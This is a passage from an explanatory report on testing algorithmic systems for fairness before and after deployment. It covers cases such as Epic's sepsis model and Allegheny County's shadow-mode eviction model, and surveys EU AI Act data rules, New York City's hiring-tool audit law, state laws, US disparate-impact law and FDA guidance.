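The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Also, when the city re-ran the analysis, it failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of the new figures differed from the published ones.

Some of the problems were avoidable. Comparing the share of positive labels in training with the share of applications that caseworkers flagged takes minutes and would have revealed the threshold problem. Asking two caseworkers to label the same applications independently would have shown how subjective the label was. The change in bias was harder to foresee. The city's best chance of catching it before the pilot was to repeat its first trial with the reweighted model on new applications, while caseworkers screened the same people. The pilot did reveal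 that the system was not working, but it wrongly sent people for investigation in the process.

### Moving a model to another hospital

A hospital that buys a model has the same problem as Pymetrics' clients, because someone else tested the model on other people. Suppose the model works worse for older patients. It will work equally well for two ethnic groups at a hospital where both have the same mix of ages, but worse for one of them at a hospital where that group is older.

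Researchers have rarely tested whether models that pass fairness checks before deployment remain fair in use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that classify fetal ultrasound images. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had not supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. None tested a remedy on new patients.

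There is more evidence on whether accuracy carries over into use. The best-known case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) recounts that at one large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Across outside studies, its AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One likely reason is that its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place when they already suspect an infection.

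Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

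Even the improved model needed a different threshold at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

Wong's team also compared AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. AUC mostly varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and no group stood out from that pattern. This is encouraging, but AUC does not show whether a hospital's chosen threshold catches the same share of sepsis cases in every group.

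The figures may also overstate the model's performance. Its alerts were already reaching doctors, and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. The number of recorded sepsis cases did not rise after the hospitals introduced the new version, so the effect was probably small.

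A model that scores lower at a new hospital may still be useful for some patients there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided patients at outside hospitals by how closely they resembled those in the training data, and found that prediction error rose as the resemblance fell. A hospital could use such an analysis to identify the patients for whom the model is accurate enough, instead of accepting or rejecting the model based on its average score.

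Fairness can also change over time at one hospital while overall accuracy looks stable, as *KAISEN* (2026) warns. It tests a monitoring method called CUSUM on gaps between groups. In one simple form, the hospital sets an allowance for the gap in error rates and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + this month's gap − allowance).

With an allowance of 4 points, monthly gaps of 5, 7, 6 and 8 points give running totals of 1, 4, 6 and 10. If the limit is 8, the alarm goes off in the fourth month, even if no single month looks alarming. The method has rarely been used to monitor the fairness of medical models, and *KAISEN* presents its own trial as a first attempt.

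### Shadow mode

Amsterdam's first trial came close to shadow mode, in which a system makes predictions on live cases but nobody acts on the predictions. The trial used applications that had already arrived rather than live ones.

*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model tested in shadow mode in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county helps tenants facing eviction to pay their rent, largely on a first-come, first-served basis. The model picks the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months. In tests on past data, about 20% of the tenants it picked did so, compared with 2% of all tenants facing eviction.

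Tests on past data can be misleading because the records may include information added after the prediction date. The researchers noticed that one surprisingly strong predictor was whether a tenant's age was missing from the original data. The county filled in missing ages when people later contacted certain services, so a recorded age could reveal that someone had sought help after the prediction date. Shadow mode rules out this mistake because later records do not yet exist when the system makes its predictions.

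On 1 September 2022 the model produced a list of 100 people, and the county continued its usual practice. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Of those 22, 17 had neither requested nor received rental assistance. Twelve people on the list received rental assistance, and four of them still used homelessness services. If the assistance kept some of the other eight housed, the figure of 22 understates the list's accuracy.

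The result matched the historical tests, which is good evidence that the researchers had removed the leaked information. But with only 100 people, the margin of error is about eight points either way. That range excludes the 2% expected from random selection, but includes the 15% that a much simpler method, ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless, had achieved on past data.

A single list is also too small to check fairness, because comparing groups among only 22 people would reveal little. In the historical tests, the two best models identified a larger share of the Black tenants who became homeless than of the White tenants who did. The researchers wanted this because Black residents face a higher risk. The models identified a slightly smaller share of the women who became homeless than of the men.

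The largest gap in the historical tests was between people who had been homeless before and people who had not, which a comparison by race and sex would not show. One of the best models identified 55% of the people who became homeless again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. The existing process mostly helped people with no history of homelessness, so replacing it with the model could have moved help away from them. The researchers were considering a separate model for this group.

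Shadow mode cannot show what happens once people act on the predictions, so the county would still not know whether paying the rent of the people on the list prevents more homelessness than paying the rent of those who apply. Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to find out. Withholding money from eligible tenants would be hard to justify, so they suggested comparing people who happened to call when funds were available with those who called when funds had run out.

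## What must be checked by law before deployment, and is it done?

As of December 2026, few laws require the checks described so far. The European Union's AI Act will require checks for representativeness and bias from December 2027. New York City requires employers to have hiring tools tested for differences in selection rates, but researchers have found published results for only a small share of employers. In most of the United States, people can sue over a discriminatory system after it has harmed them, which gives companies a reason to test without specifying what tests to run.

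### What the AI Act asks of data

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. It binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible.

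The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". It ties the standard to the system's purpose, the people on whom it will be used and the place where it will operate. If a skin cancer detector trained on Austrian and Australian patients were intended for use in southern Spain, its provider would therefore have to consider whether the data suit patients there. Providers can combine several datasets to meet the standard.

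Article 10 also requires providers to:

- set out their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, which in the health-cost case would have meant stating that cost stood in for illness;
- look for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs;
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
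- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them.

Future inputs matter because a model's outputs can change them. If a policing model sends more officers to one district, they will record more crime there, and the next version will learn from those records.

These duties cover two of the three checks, representativeness and historical bias. They concern data rather than outputs, so a provider could meet them and still have a model with unequal error rates across groups. Other articles require testing and an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

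The Commission's summary of Article 10, which is not legally binding, is stricter than the article because it omits the article's qualification to the requirement that data be "free of errors". Few providers could meet the unqualified standard, since even widely used datasets such as ImageNet contain wrong labels.

### A later start and a wider permission

Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply with Article 10 of the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that deadline to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Since no provider has to comply with Article 10 yet, compliance can't be measured.

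The same regulation made it easier to test for bias. EU privacy law prohibits processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex don't count as sensitive data under this rule. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses that provision. The new Article 4a extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

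artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out the conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must protect the sensitive data, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Some of these safeguards may make testing harder. If outside auditors count as "other parties", they cannot see the individual records. A company that deletes its data after correcting a bias may also have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned.

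The extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but an employer that buys a hiring tool is allowed, but not required, to test it using applicants' ethnicity.

### Standards for "sufficiently representative"

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the technical standards that are meant to turn Article 10's general wording into instructions. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one officially recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Davenport (2025), the convenor of one of the committee's working groups, presented the article's requirements in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

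The committee missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A standard that sets a single numerical threshold seems unlikely to work, because the number of records needed for each group depends on the task. A more useful standard could require providers to define the target population, justify their choice of groups and report the number of cases in each group.

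### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested its results within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

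The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to act on the audit results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking laws against discrimination.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, 120 from one group and 80 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

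Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. According to the city's guidance, the employers need not have hired for the same type of job, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own data. Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as Pymetrics' results showed.

An audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, it could omit a group of 199 people, which would usually be large enough to detect a fall in the selection rate from 40% to 30%. The guidance also bars auditors from inferring race or sex, so the calculations exclude applicants who do not state them.

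### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. Among the 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law, they found audit reports for 14 (5%) and notices to candidates for 12 (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every published audit. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

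These figures are not compliance rates, because some employers do not use such tools and others may have published audits that the researchers could not find. Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside other information can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this uncertainty.

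Renewals are somewhat better evidence about compliance, because an employer that published one audit has usually accepted that the law applies. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### What the published audits contain

Of the 116 audits in those 44 reports, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Auditors were therefore applying even the basic formula differently.

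About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and the city sets no requirements for test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats anyone.

Missing answers were a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

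s / (a + x) to (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose an audit records 100 applicants from a group, of whom 45 were selected, and another 100 applicants did not state their group. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 72.5%. If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.90, but the true one could be as low as 0.45.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This extreme case assumes that every applicant with missing data belongs to the group in question. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves considerable doubt about the published results.

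Job applicants would struggle to use these audits. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of them. Several large employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to have posted results from the same analyses, so a reader could not tell how any one employer used the tool.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

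The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. This is a serious weakness because applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them.

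Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado came closest of any state to imposing a broad duty to prevent discrimination by AI. Its 2024 act would have required companies using high-risk systems to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination". The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new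 act drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

The table gives the main rules in the three states, all of which are binding once in force.

| Rule | In force | Main requirements | Test of results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | October 2025 | No discriminatory use; keep records for four years | Not required, but relevant evidence in a dispute |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | January 2026 | No discriminatory use; notice to workers; no use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups | Not specified |
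| California privacy regulations | January 2027 for automated decisions | Notice; a right to opt out in many cases; written risk assessment | Not specified |
| Colorado's replacement act | January 2027 | Notice; correction of wrong data; human review in some cases | Not required |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the Illinois amendments as part of a wider push by states and cities for transparency. Their ban on using zip codes as a stand-in covers one common proxy, but a written application contains many others.

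California's employment regulations give companies a more direct reason to test. In a discrimination case, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Ignoring a problem that the test found may therefore weaken the employer's defense.

California's privacy rules and Colorado's act both start applying to automated decisions on 1 January 2027, but they cover different systems, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) stresses in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, while Colorado's act also covers technology that materially influences a decision. A company may therefore be able to avoid California's rules, but not Colorado's, by having a person properly review each recommendation.

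In Colorado, people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for corrections and sometimes for human review, but only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In the October draft of the detailed rules, the attorney general kept the January start date and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind the state, and asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules are published.

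### Federal law and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, requires no test before deployment. It prohibits treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait (disparate treatment) and practices that disproportionately harm a group without sufficient justification (disparate impact).

A disparate impact case has up to three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. A low impact ratio is therefore evidence of discrimination but doesn't prove it.

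In April 2025 an executive order by President Trump made enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority for federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive its funding. This month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission continued the same policy by deciding to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. None of these actions changes Title VII, so workers can still sue.

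According to the order, disparate impact liability treats unequal outcomes as discrimination even when nobody intended to discriminate, and leads employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The main argument on the other side comes from the Supreme Court's decision in the Duke Power case, which held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job.

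The objection has some merit if employers treat the four-fifths rule as a quota, but the law lets them justify a difference in selection rates. The case for liability regardless of intention is especially strong for machine learning, because an employer could otherwise defend a model like Amazon's by pointing out that nobody had programmed it to penalise the word "women's".

The administration has also opposed state laws on AI discrimination. In July 2026 it proposed action against state AI laws and named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado had already repealed the ban.

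### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* may help settle whether the supplier of a hiring tool, and not only the employer, can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

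On 16 May 2025 the judge granted preliminary collective certification. The order, which Barach cites, allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim, but it did not decide whether the software discriminates. If Workday is held liable, suppliers will have a much stronger reason to test their tools than they have under New York's law, which places the duty on employers.

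Intentional discrimination is easier to prove when someone has written it into the software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Plaintiffs suing over a trained model will rarely have such a clear rule to cite.

### Medical devices

Health regulators in the United States and Britain have mostly set out their expectations about representative data in guidance. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and Health Canada published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. Another is that devices should be tested in clinically relevant conditions, including on important subgroups.

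The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent the patients who will use the device, and report its performance by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach. But they have good reason to follow it, because the agency can refuse to authorise a device if the evidence is inadequate.

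Public documents rarely show whether manufacturers met these expectations. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries for 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, and the devices predate the 2025 draft. But a hospital that relies on a summary usually cannot tell whether the device was tested on patients like its own.
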